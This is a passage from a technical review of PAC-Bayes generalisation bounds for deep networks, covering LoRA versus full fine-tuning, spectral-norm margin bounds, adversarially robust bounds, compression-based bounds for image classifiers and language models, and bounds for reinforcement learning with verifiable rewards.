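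Dziugaite and colleagues concede that anyone who wants only the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and test on a small remainder. They argue that a held-out test shows only that a network generalises, whereas their bound concerns a posterior that depends on all the data, and so may help to explain generalisation through the stability of training. This partly answers the objection, because a small KL divergence does show that the last 18,000 digits barely changed the network, which is a fact about the training method. It does not explain why the first 42,000 produced a good network. Such a bound therefore gives only weak support to the argument about model growth, because the growth it measures starts from a network that already performs well.

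### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a pretrained weight matrix fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to it. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536, which is 256 times fewer.

The appendix of *FragileFlow* applies the same Gaussian formula to full fine-tuning and LoRA. In full fine-tuning, the coordinates are the changes to all the pretrained weights, and d is the number of those weights. With LoRA, the coordinates are the entries of the thin matrices, and d counts only those entries. In both cases the prior is centred at zero, which corresponds to the unchanged pretrained model.

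The full matrix and the adapter differ most clearly in the width term. If the posterior's standard deviation is half the prior's, this term is about 5.3 million nats for the full matrix and about 21,000 for the adapter. If the widths are equal, the term is zero in both cases, and at first sight the number of trained parameters no longer seems to matter.

The dimension d still matters indirectly, because the network has to tolerate the weight noise. A Gaussian noise vector in d dimensions has a length of about σ_Q√d. *FragileFlow* gives one sufficient condition for passing from the random network to the fixed one, which limits this length to an amount that depends on the classification margin and on how fast the scores change with the weights. If that limit is the same for full fine-tuning of the matrix as for the adapter, full fine-tuning needs a standard deviation one-sixteenth as large.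 With a prior of matching width, the same distance then adds 256 times as many nats to the complexity term.

In practice, distances in LoRA's parameters and in the full weights are not directly comparable. Multiplying one of LoRA's thin matrices by ten and dividing the other by ten leaves their product, and so the network, unchanged. But if each matrix had a Frobenius norm of 1, this rescaling raises the sum of their squared norms from 2 to about 100. LoRA's smaller d is an advantage in the formula, but it does not guarantee a smaller KL divergence. *FragileFlow* leaves a systematic comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning to future work.

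### Priors based on description length

A Gaussian prior measures change by distance, while a discrete prior measures it by description length. As in the derandomisation with a countable prior, a network whose description takes k bits gets probability 2^(−k) and adds k·ln 2 nats to the complexity term. The analyst has to fix the code before seeing the data, and no complete description can be the beginning of another, so that these probabilities add up to at most one.

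The code may take the pretrained network as given and describe only the changes. Suppose fine-tuning alters 100 of a million weights. Identifying each changed weight takes about 20 bits, and recording its change to useful precision takes perhaps 8 more. The whole description takes about 2,800 bits, or 1,900 nats, plus a few bits for the number of changes. Storing all million weights at 8 bits each would take 5.5 million nats.

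When a Gaussian posterior is much narrower than the prior, each further halving of its standard deviation adds about ln 2 nats, or one bit, per weight to the KL divergence. A narrow posterior is therefore like a weight written to many binary places. Dziugaite and Roy trace this idea to Hinton and van Camp (1993) and to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), who described flat minima as places where a few bits per weight are enough. At a sharp minimum, rounding the weights that coarsely would raise the error.

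Distance and description length can give very different complexity terms. If fine-tuning moves a single weight by 20, a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1 gives a distance term of 20,000 nats, while a code for sparse changes takes about 20 nats. Now suppose fine-tuning moves each of a million weights by 0.0002, up or down at random. The total distance is 0.2 and the distance term is 2 nats, but recording the million signs exactly takes 693,000 nats. The code can leave out the signs only if the network works equally well when the analyst rounds the changes to zero.

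## How do weight norms enter the bound?

The Gaussian formula turns a noise width into a complexity term, but it does not specify how wide the noise can be before it spoils the network's predictions. Dziugaite and Roy measured this one trained network at a time. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017; conference version 2018) gives a general formula. This is the margin method described earlier. It requires weight noise that changes every score by less than γ/4, where γ is the required lead of the correct class, and the norms of the weight matrices determine how wide such noise can be.

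### How far the output moves when the weights move

Take a network with L layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ, and every layer except the last then sets negative values to zero, an operation known as ReLU. The inputs are vectors of length at most B. Now add a weight perturbation Uᵢ to each layer, with a spectral norm of at most 1/L times that of Wᵢ. The lemma of Neyshabur and colleagues states that

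change in output ≤ e · B · (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂) · (‖U₁‖₂/‖W₁‖₂ + … + ‖U_L‖₂/‖W_L‖₂),

where ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm and e is about 2.718.

The proof bounds the error one layer at a time. At each layer, the perturbed matrix multiplies the error from earlier layers by at most (1 + 1/L)‖Wᵢ‖₂. The perturbation also adds a new error of at most ‖Uᵢ‖₂ times the length of the incoming signal, and that length is at most B times the product of the earlier spectral norms. ReLU cannot enlarge the error, because setting negative values to zero never moves two numbers further apart. Over L layers, the factors of 1 + 1/L multiply to less than e.

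Suppose a network has ten layers of spectral norm 2, the inputs have length 1, and each weight perturbation is 1% as large as its layer. The norms multiply to 1,024 and the relative perturbations sum to 0.1, so the output moves by at most 278. If every layer has spectral norm 1, the output moves by at most 0.27. These worst-case figures assume that the error always points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In a real network the output usually moves much less.

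### From the lemma to the bound

The prior is a Gaussian centred at zero, and the posterior is a Gaussian of the same width σ centred on the trained weights. A ReLU network computes the same function if one layer doubles and another halves, so the proof can assume that all layers have the same spectral norm β. Let h be the width of the network, meaning the largest number of units in a layer. A standard inequality for random matrices shows that, in at least half of all draws, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h ln(4Lh)). Putting this into the lemma and requiring the output to move by less than γ/4 gives

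σ = γ / (42 · L · B · β^(L−1) · √(h ln(4Lh))).

For ten layers of 1,000 units, with β, B and γ all equal to 1, σ is about 0.000023. A random matrix of that size with spectral norm 1 has entries of about 0.016, so the noise is roughly 700 times smaller than the weights. Raising β to 2 makes σ another 512 times smaller.

To complete the proof, the analyst discards the draws that move the output too far, which at most doubles the KL divergence and adds two nats. The width σ depends on the trained weights through β, so the analyst also takes a union bound over candidate values. For ten layers and 50,000 examples, about 17 candidates are enough, and they add less than three nats.

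Because the two widths are equal, the KL divergence is the squared length of the weight vector divided by 2σ². Inserting the formula for σ gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over n training examples,

risk ≤ margin error + O( √( (B² L² h ln(Lh) · Φ + ln(Ln/δ)) / (γ² n) ) ),

where Φ = (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂)² · (‖W₁‖_F²/‖W₁‖₂² + … + ‖W_L‖_F²/‖W_L‖₂²).

The margin error is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, and O(…) omits a constant factor. Later papers call Φ the spectral complexity.

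The spectral norms limit how wide the noise can be, while the Frobenius norms measure the weights' distance from the prior's centre. Centring the prior on the initial or pretrained weights would therefore replace the Frobenius norms with distances from those weights, although the proof would need a substitute for the step that rebalances the layers. The product of spectral norms would remain in the bound, and it would still be large for a fine-tuned network that stays close to a pretrained network with large spectral norms.

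### Depth and norm growth

If each of ten layers has spectral norm 2, the squared product of the norms is 2²⁰, or about one million. At norm 1 this factor is 1, at norm 1.1 it is 6.7, and at norm 1.5 it is about 3,300. For a fixed norm above 1, the factor grows exponentially with depth, so twenty layers of norm 2 give about a trillion. The bound takes a square root, which halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential.

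The Frobenius norms of the layers enter the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues only through a sum. Some earlier bounds multiplied these norms across the layers, which is much worse. A random matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and spectral norm 1 has a Frobenius norm of about 16, so the squared product for ten such layers would be about 10²⁴.

The bound rises when the product of the norms grows faster than the margins. If the weights in every layer of the ten-layer network double, the product of the norms and all the margins grow by a factor of 1,024, and the bound stays the same once γ is rescaled to match. The norms can also be too small for a given γ. No score can exceed B times the product of the norms, so if the product falls below γ/(2B), every training example has a margin below γ and counts as an error.

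The other factors remain even when every layer has spectral norm 1. For ten layers of 1,000 units, L²h ln(Lh) is about 921,000. Each squared ratio of Frobenius to spectral norm lies between 1, for a matrix that stretches only one direction, and 1,000, for one that stretches all directions equally. With B = γ and 50,000 examples, the square root is therefore at least 13.6 before multiplying by the constant factor, and the bound is vacuous.

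Neyshabur and colleagues compare their result with bounds based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that a class of networks can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks, the VC dimension grows roughly as L²h². Ignoring logarithms, the norm-based bound is smaller only if the squared ratios are well below h/L, which is 100 in this example. For a random matrix, the squared ratio is about 250. The norm-based bound therefore improves on the VC bounds only if the trained weights have some structure, such as low rank. Keeping the spectral norms small does not by itself create that structure.

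In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky also proved a bound containing the product of spectral norms, using a different method. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised version of that bound is strictly better than their own. But their PAC-Bayes proof is simpler and easier to modify.

### Capping the spectral norm

The theorem is a reason to limit the spectral norm of every layer during training, which is called spectral normalisation. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, scale down any weight matrix whose spectral norm exceeds a set cap. To estimate the norm, they multiply a vector alternately by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction the matrix stretches most. One repetition per training step is enough, because each step changes the weights only slightly.

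Weight decay restrains the weights differently, by penalising the Frobenius norm. A matrix that stretches 1,000 directions by 1 has the same Frobenius norm as a matrix that stretches a single direction by 31.6, so weight decay penalises them equally. But the product of squared spectral norms is 1 for ten layers of the first kind and 10³⁰ for ten layers of the second. The sum of ratios is 10,000 for the first kind and 10 for the second, which offsets very little of the difference.

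Farnia and colleagues tested spectral normalisation with three attacks. The fast gradient method takes one step of fixed length in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The projected gradient method takes several smaller steps, 15 in these experiments, and stays within the same distance of the original input. That distance was 5% of the average length of an input. Wasserstein risk minimisation replaces the fixed distance with a penalty on the squared length of the perturbation.

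They trained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Spectral normalisation raised its test accuracy under the three attacks by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points. Nearly all of the 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method improved. They chose the cap from four to six candidates using 500 validation pictures, so these results do not show that a norm of 1 is best.

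Spectral normalisation also made AlexNet more resistant to all three attacks when it was trained on clean images. The PAC-Bayes argument can't explain this result, because it assumes low training error under attack. A more direct explanation is that small spectral norms also damp input perturbations. This damping may account for some of the gains after training on attacks too, so those gains are not clear evidence for the complexity term.

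### Why attacked inputs make the proof harder

In the original lemma, the input stays the same when the weights change. But an attacker uses the network's weights to choose the input perturbation, so perturbing the weights also changes the attacked input. The fast gradient method, for example, follows the gradient of the loss but always takes a step of length ε. Where the gradient is almost zero, a tiny weight perturbation can reverse the gradient's direction and move the attacked input by 2ε.

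Farnia and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the gradient has length at least κ at every input within ε of the possible data. They also assume a smooth activation function, which allows tanh but rules out ReLU. Without ReLU, they cannot rebalance the layers in the proof, so they assume that the spectral norms already lie within a fixed factor of their geometric mean.

For the fast gradient method, their bound multiplies the product of spectral norms by a further factor,

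1 + (ε/κ) · (‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂) · (‖W₁‖₂ + ‖W₁‖₂‖W₂‖₂ + … + ‖W₁‖₂ × … × ‖W_L‖₂).

When ε = κ, this factor is 11 for ten layers of norm 1 and about 2.1 million for ten layers of norm 2. The spectral complexity contains the square of this factor. The bound tends to infinity as κ approaches zero.

Farnia and colleagues measured the lengths of a spectrally normalised AlexNet's gradients on its training images and found them consistent with the assumption. But the theorem requires the assumption to hold at every input near the possible data, which is much harder to check. The assumption also conflicts with successful training, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is close to zero when a network is confident and correct.

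Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023) removed these extra assumptions in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*. They track the lowest margin within distance ε of the original input instead of the scores at the attacked input.

If two functions differ by at most c throughout a region, their minimum values there differ by at most c, even if the minima are at different points. For example, suppose the margin has two low points on opposite sides of the original input, with values 0.50 and 0.51. A weight perturbation that changes the margin by at most 0.02 everywhere may make the second point the lower one, moving the attacked input to the other side, but the lowest margin still changes by at most 0.02. The proof can therefore compare the original and perturbed networks at the same attacked input, where the original lemma applies. That input can have length up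 to B + ε, rather than B.

The resulting theorem is Neyshabur and colleagues' theorem with B + ε in place of B. Its margin error counts every training example whose margin is at most γ at some point within distance ε of the example. If ε is 5% of B, the complexity term rises by only about 5% for fixed weights and γ.

Training on attacks widened the measured generalisation gap by far more than that. Xiao and colleagues report that VGG networks, a family of deep image classifiers, had a gap on CIFAR-10 of 9.2 percentage points in ordinary training and 51.4 points when trained and tested under attack. They suggest the weights are responsible, because training on attacks produces a larger spectral complexity relative to the margins. The computed bound rose from 1.3 billion to 60 billion, which fits this explanation, but values this large are useless as limits on an error rate. The bound is also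 a poor predictor of how the gap differs between datasets. On MNIST, the gap under attack was 9.7 points, nearly the same as the ordinary gap on CIFAR-10, but the bound was about 40,000 times smaller.

The theorem extends to networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Each layer then contributes ‖Wᵢ‖₂ + 1 to the product instead of ‖Wᵢ‖₂. With ten such layers of norm 1, the factor is one million again, and reducing it to 6.7 requires norms of 0.1. Capping the norms at 1 therefore removes the exponential dependence on depth only in networks without skip connections.

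### The attack is the same in training and at test

Both sets of theorems use the same ε, and the same measure of perturbation size, for the training error and the test error. If ε is a Euclidean distance of 2.44, the value used for AlexNet, the theorem of Xiao and colleagues uses the training error under attacks of up to that size to bound the test error under the same attacks. The theorem holds for any weights, however they were obtained, so ε could instead be set to 5. The bound would then contain the training error under attacks of up to size 5, and training on attacks of size 2.44 does not ensure that this error is low.

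A bound for one set of perturbations also covers every smaller set inside it. Changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.044 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of 2.44, so a bound for distances up to 2.44 also covers attacks that change each number by at most 0.044. It does not cover a larger limit per number or a blur that moves the picture further than 2.44.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a version for any set of permitted attacked inputs, in which the greatest length in the set replaces B + ε. The set could include blurred pictures, but the training error would then have to account for the worst blurred version of each training picture. So the theorem can handle many types of perturbation, as long as training and test use the same ones. A later section covers bounds on the average risk over random perturbations, rather than the worst case.

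The bound requires the training error under the worst perturbation within the permitted distance. Real attacks find only some of the harmful perturbations, so the training error measured with them is usually too low.

### Noise shaped to the network

The proofs above use noise of the same width in every direction, so the most sensitive direction limits the width everywhere. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* lets the width vary by direction. The analyst chooses a sensitivity matrix A such that, for every weight perturbation u, the length of Au is at least the largest change in any score. Minimising an upper bound on the KL divergence then gives an explicit formula for the noise, which is narrower in directions where the output is more sensitive. If A stretches a direction by a factor a, the posterior variance in that direction is proportional to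 1/(1 + c·a²), where c increases with the squared length of the weight vector and decreases with the squared margin.

The benefit depends on A. If A treats all the weights in a layer alike, the factor h ln(Lh) in the bound becomes h². For ten layers of 1,000 units, h² is about 109 times larger, so the new bound is looser than the 2017 one. If only K directions in each layer affect the output, where K is the number of classes, the factor becomes K. With ten classes, the factor falls from about 9,200 to 10, and the complexity term becomes about 30 times smaller.

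On a single input, small weight perturbations can change K scores in at most K independent ways, which is the argument for using K directions. But the relevant directions vary from input to input, and the margin condition has to hold for all inputs at once. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework* states that a structured A, which gives the smaller factor, yields a valid bound only for networks whose sensitivity matches the structure, and that other networks need the looser version. For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, the framework gives bounds that depend on the filter's entries instead of the full weight matrix. All of these bounds still multiply norms across the layers, and the framework leaves attacked inputs as an extension.

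*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds on Xiao and colleagues' treatment of attacks but allows the noise in different weights to be correlated. In a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, independent noise of width σ has a spectral norm of about 63σ, but if all the entries move together by σ, the norm is 1,000σ. Correlated noise may therefore have to be much narrower to preserve the margin. Correlation also moves the posterior further from a prior with independent weights, which raises the KL divergence.

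Their bound therefore depends on the correlations between weights, and they penalise these correlations during training. They estimate the correlations with a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the loss around the trained weights. In practice, the penalty applies to correlations between the outputs of the network's units.

Jin and colleagues report that the penalty improves both generalisation and resistance to attacks, alone and combined with other methods of training on attacks. Their experiments include vision transformers and attacks measured in several norms. The theorem covers only attacks within a fixed Euclidean distance, so the bound does not predict any improvement against other attacks. Even for Euclidean attacks, the penalty only approximates the correlations in the theorem, so an improvement in accuracy is weak evidence that the bound explains it.

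## How tight are the bounds for large networks?

The theorem of Neyshabur and colleagues permits very little weight noise, and the KL divergence grows with the inverse square of the noise width. The example network with ten layers of 1,000 units has about ten million weights with a typical size of 0.016, and the theorem permits noise of width 0.000023. If training moves each weight by only 0.001, the total distance is about 3.2, and the distance term in the Gaussian formula exceeds nine billion nats. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is then about 300, which gives an upper bound of about 30,000% on the error rate.

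Measuring the tolerable noise, instead of deriving it from norms, greatly reduces the distance term. If the same network still works with noise of width 0.01, the term falls to 50,000 nats. But that is still one nat per training example, so with a training error of 2%, even the kl form of the bound allows an error rate of 67%.

When the prior and posterior are equally wide, each weight adds to the KL divergence half the square of its movement divided by the noise width. To bring the bound down to 15% for a network with ten million weights, the total KL divergence can be only 5,000 nats, so a typical weight may move by only about a thirtieth of the noise width. At the same KL divergence per example, a typical weight in a language model with seven billion weights and 10,000 training documents may move by about one two-thousandth of the noise width.

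Bounds that hold for every network of a given architecture do no better, because they need roughly as many training examples as the network has weights. Dziugaite and Roy point out that a first layer of 72 units is already too large for MNIST, since its 56,448 weights outnumber the 55,000 digits in their training set.

They also tracked a bound based on the path norm, which multiplies the absolute weights along each route from input to output and adds up the products. Ordinary starting weights made this bound vacuous before training began, so they started from weights 400 times smaller. The bound still became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, when the network was barely better than guessing. A strong enough penalty on the path norm kept the bound below 100%, but the training error then stayed at 20–30% and the bound was no lower than 50%, the error rate of guessing.

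### Optimising the bound

Dziugaite and Roy did much better with the method described earlier, which adjusts the posterior to minimise the bound. They trained six networks, with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights each, on the two-class version of MNIST. After 20 passes of SGD, they ran 200,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound.

The error rate has no useful gradient, so to find a posterior they minimised a smooth loss that is never smaller than the error rate. They also used the square-root form of the bound in place of the kl form. The theorem holds for every posterior, so they could return to the error rate and the kl form to calculate the final bounds. Nobody can calculate the average training error of a random network exactly, so they estimated it from 150,000 random sets of weights and allowed for the sampling error. The final bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

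The bounds lay between 16.1% and 22.3%, about five to six times the random networks' error rates of 3.2–3.5% on test digits. The original SGD networks had test error rates of 1.3–1.8%. The bounds rose slowly with size, from 17.0% for the smallest network to 22.3% for the largest, which had seven times as many weights. For the network trained on random labels, the complexity term alone was 1.35, so the bound was vacuous, as it should be for a network that had learned nothing that generalises.

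These figures apply only to the random networks. The SGD weights lie well inside the posterior, and none of 10,000 draws from the posterior was closer to its centre, with distance measured in noise widths. The SGD network may plausibly generalise for the same reason as the random networks, but the theorem does not cover it.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) trained networks on a PAC-Bayes bound from the start, instead of adjusting a network that SGD had already trained. Their guarantee also applies to networks with randomly sampled weights.

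### Compressing the network

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) used description length instead of distance. They removed most of a trained network's weights and rounded the rest to a small set of shared values, called a codebook. The description consists of the codebook, the positions of the remaining weights, and the codebook entry used for each one.

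As a rough calculation, suppose a network has four million weights, a tenth of them survive pruning, and the codebook has 16 values. Encoding the surviving weights takes 1.6 million bits for their values and about 1.9 million for their positions. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures, so the KL divergence is about 1.9 nats per picture. If the compressed network misclassifies 35% of the training pictures, the bound on its expected error rate is about 98%.

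That bound is barely informative, since guessing at random among 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%. To improve it, Zhou and colleagues added random noise to the surviving weights. If a network works equally well with any of four neighbouring codebook values, two of the four bits that specify each value are unnecessary, and the bound with noise effectively doesn't count them. Their published bound on ImageNet error was 96.5%, the first non-vacuous bound for that dataset.

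Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, compressed networks during training instead of afterwards. They fixed the starting weights and a large random matrix in advance, then trained only d numbers, which the matrix turned into changes to all the weights. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate the matrix, so the description of the trained network needs only the d numbers.

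They also rounded these numbers to L levels, which they learned together with the numbers themselves, and gave the more frequent levels shorter codes. If H is the average information in one rounded number, in bits, the whole description takes at most

⌈d·H⌉ + L·(16 + ⌈log₂ d⌉) + 2 bits.

The middle term is the number of bits needed to store the levels and their frequencies. With 3,000 numbers, seven levels and H = 2, the total is about 6,200 bits, or less than a kilobyte. For 50,000 examples, this is only 0.09 nats per example. But a network that can move in so few directions fits its training data less well. If it gets 40% of the training examples wrong, the bound is about 61%, two thirds of which is training error. A larger d lowers the training error but lengthens the description, so Lotfi and colleagues searched for the best compromise on each dataset.

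The table gives bounds on the error rate, in per cent, from their comparison. All use priors that do not depend on the training data.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Network covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 90 | 90 | 99 | 99.9 | |
| Zhou and colleagues | 46 | 100 | 100 | 96.5 | Pruned and rounded, with or without weight noise |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 21.7 | 90.0 | 100 | none | Random weights |
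| Lotfi and colleagues | 11.6 | 58.2 | 94.6 | 93.5 | Trained in a subspace and rounded |

Even the best bound in that column is more than ten times the error rate of an ordinary network, which misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. The bound also covers a different network, one that has to be trained in a random subspace for the guarantee to apply. Its advantage over Dziugaite and Roy's result is that it covers a network with fixed weights.

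Learning the prior from part of the data lowers the bounds in the last row to 1.4%, 16.6%, 44.4% and 40.9%. Lotfi and colleagues do not think these lower bounds explain generalisation better. On CIFAR-10, they found that testing the prior alone on held-out data gave a bound about as good as earlier PAC-Bayes bounds with learned priors, which supports the objection to such priors discussed above.

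### From error rates to language models

The standard theorem assumes a bounded loss, such as an error rate, which always lies between 0 and 1. It does not apply to the usual loss of a language model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily small.

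*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) solved this by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the guess gets 1% of the weight, every token has a probability of at least one in five million, so the loss cannot exceed 15.4 nats. The mixing adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss.

We must now multiply the complexity term by the range of the loss, which is 15.4 nats. At 0.1 nats of KL divergence per example, this gives 0.22 times 15.4, or 3.4 nats. A model with a training loss of 3.5 nats would have a bound of 6.9 nats, well below the 10.8 nats of guessing. A loss of 3.5 nats is equivalent to choosing among 33 equally likely tokens, and 6.9 nats to choosing among about 1,000. A non-vacuous bound therefore doesn't rule out a language model that writes nonsense.

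The 2023 bounds covered a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The group trained it with low-rank adapters confined to a random subspace and then rounded the result. They counted each document as one example because the tokens within a document depend on one another.

A successor paper from 2024 counts tokens instead, which makes the sample far larger. It relies on an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. The bound then applies to the expected loss on the next token, averaged over the contexts in the training text. The guarantee therefore covers other possible continuations of passages the model has trained on, and extending it to entirely new documents requires a further argument. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), credits Lotfi and colleagues with non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

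In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied how token-level bounds change as model size and training data increase together to make the best use of the available computation. The number of weights per training token stays roughly constant, so that part of the bound does not improve. But in larger models the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the weights to a given number of bits raises the loss less. The bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss therefore tightens with scale. Here too, the bound applies to a rounded version of the model.

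### A bound for adapters, and its rank limit

Guo also derives a bound for LoRA adapters and tests it on Meta's Llama-2 language models. The posterior is a Gaussian over the adapter's weights, and the complexity term grows with the square root of the number of weights divided by the number of examples. A rank-16 adapter for the smallest model has 8.4 million weights, compared with 6.7 billion in the model.

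Guo fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, and divided each loss by that of a uniform guess, so a bound above 1 is vacuous. Counting documents gave bounds of 1.148, 1.117 and 1.071 for the models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Counting tokens gave 0.918, 0.873 and 0.822. When Guo varied the rank, the bound rose from 0.856 at rank 4 to 1.071 at rank 64. Guo concludes that rank 32 is the practical limit for this amount of data.

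There is good reason to doubt these figures. The smallest model's reported training loss is 0.847, or about 9.1 nats per token on Guo's scale. That is equivalent to choosing among more than 9,000 equally likely tokens, and Llama-2 does far better without any fine-tuning.

Guo states a complexity term of about 0.18 for another example, which has a rank-16 adapter and 2,000 documents. Putting the same numbers into the thesis's formula gives about 8 for a single weight matrix and about 65 for the 64 matrices that the adapter changes. The formula omits a constant factor and a logarithm, but the thesis does not show that these account for a difference of more than a hundredfold.

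Even if the calculations are right, the limit on the rank applies only to the bound, and an adapter of rank 64 may generalise well or poorly when its bound is vacuous. The Gaussian formula does not imply a limit at rank 32 either, because the weights of a high-rank adapter may move very little. The guarantee is also for adapters with random noise in their weights, but users deploy the adapter without that noise.

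### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The most informative recent results are for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a language model writes answers, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers that pass. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Because accuracy lies between 0 and 1, the bound doesn't require mixing the model's predictions with a uniform guess.

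They face a different difficulty, because the model chooses its tokens at random, with probabilities determined by its weights. Zhu and colleagues separate the randomness from the weights with the Gumbel-max trick. Before the model writes anything, they draw a random number for every possible token at every position. At each position, the model then picks the token whose score plus random number is highest. Answers keep exactly their usual probabilities, but each is now a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights. The random numbers have the same distribution for every model, so the compression argument works as before.

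Let C be the description length in bits, n the number of training prompts, and k the number of answers per prompt. Let n₀ be the size of a random sample of prompts on which the analyst measures accuracy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy on new prompts is at least the measured accuracy minus

(1 + 1/√k) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(3/δ)) / (2n) ) + √( ln(3/δ) / (2n₀) ).

To make C small, Zhu and colleagues train the model in stages. They start from Qwen3.5-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, and use reinforcement learning to train an ordinary adapter of rank 64. This adapter is the "teacher" for a much smaller "student" adapter. They train the student on its own answers, using the teacher's probabilities for each token to adjust it. The student has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all. Finally, they round these numbers to five levels.

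The descriptions of what the student has learned take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, so each fits in a kilobyte. The model's four billion other weights don't add to this length, because the prior takes the pretrained network as given.

Zhu and colleagues tested four fields, with training sets of 456,285 mathematics questions, 504,885 programming tasks, 438,908 general-knowledge questions, and 2.5 million requests to translate into SQL, a language for querying databases. They measured accuracy on 4,096 prompts with 64 answers each. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives a bound about 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy in mathematics, 8 points below it in programming and general knowledge, and 6 points below it in SQL, which agrees with the range of 6–11 points that they report. The bounds were 9–51 points above the accuracy of the original Qwen model, so they guarantee that some of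 the improvement carries over to new prompts.

The student has fixed weights, and people could deploy it as it stands. The guarantee does not cover the teacher, which is more accurate. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' performance.

A non-vacuous bound requires far heavier compression than fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter normally involves, which matters for the argument about model growth. An ordinary adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, gave a vacuous bound on the same model however coarsely Zhu and colleagues rounded it. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the bound by 15% on average, so without the teacher this compression makes the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues add that nobody has shown the method to work for much larger models.

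The bound is valid only if Qwen3.5's pretraining data did not include the prompts used to compute it. Several of the question sets were public years before the model's release in 2026, so an outsider cannot rule out that the pretraining data included some of these prompts.

The SQL result also depends on whether new requests concern databases already in the data. The 2.5 million requests cover 16,583 databases, about 153 requests for each. Treating all the requests as independent is reasonable if new requests concern the same databases. If they concern new databases, the number of independent examples is closer to 16,583, and the formula gives a bound about 48 points below the measured accuracy instead of 6.

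## Do the quantities in the bound track generalisation?

A tight bound may explain little, as with the bounds that use learned priors. But even a bound in the billions could be informative if it were reliably higher for networks with larger generalisation gaps. Researchers have therefore also checked whether the main quantities in the bounds (weight norms, distance from the starting weights, and sharpness) rise and fall with the measured gap.

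### More data, larger norms

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, varied the size of the training set. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST and stopped each run once the network classified 99% of its training digits with a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training digits. But the networks trained on more digits ended up further from their starting weights and had larger spectral norms. As a result, the bounds of Neyshabur and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues grew roughly as m^0.68. At these rates, ten times as many digits would cut the test error by more than 60% and make the bounds almost five times larger.

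For a fixed noise width, the distance term per example shrinks only if the squared distance grows more slowly than the training set. Fitting a larger training set usually takes more updates, which can move the weights further.

Weight norms also grow with training time. Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by scaling up the scores. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, the norm then grows like the logarithm of the training time while the direction of the weights converges. At that rate, the norm after a million steps is about twice the norm after a thousand, although the classifier's decisions may hardly have changed.

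Step 3 of the argument, that the complexity term rises with model growth, is still true. But a network that has grown more may generalise better, because it has learned from more data. Comparing the growth of two networks is therefore informative only if they had similar training sets and schedules.

### A classifier that fails on a typical sample

Nagarajan and Kolter also asked whether replacing the norms with a better measure could make such bounds useful. Most bounds for fixed networks rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the generalisation gap for a whole set of networks at once. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed problems where this set is too large to give a useful bound, even when it contains only the networks that training is likely to produce.

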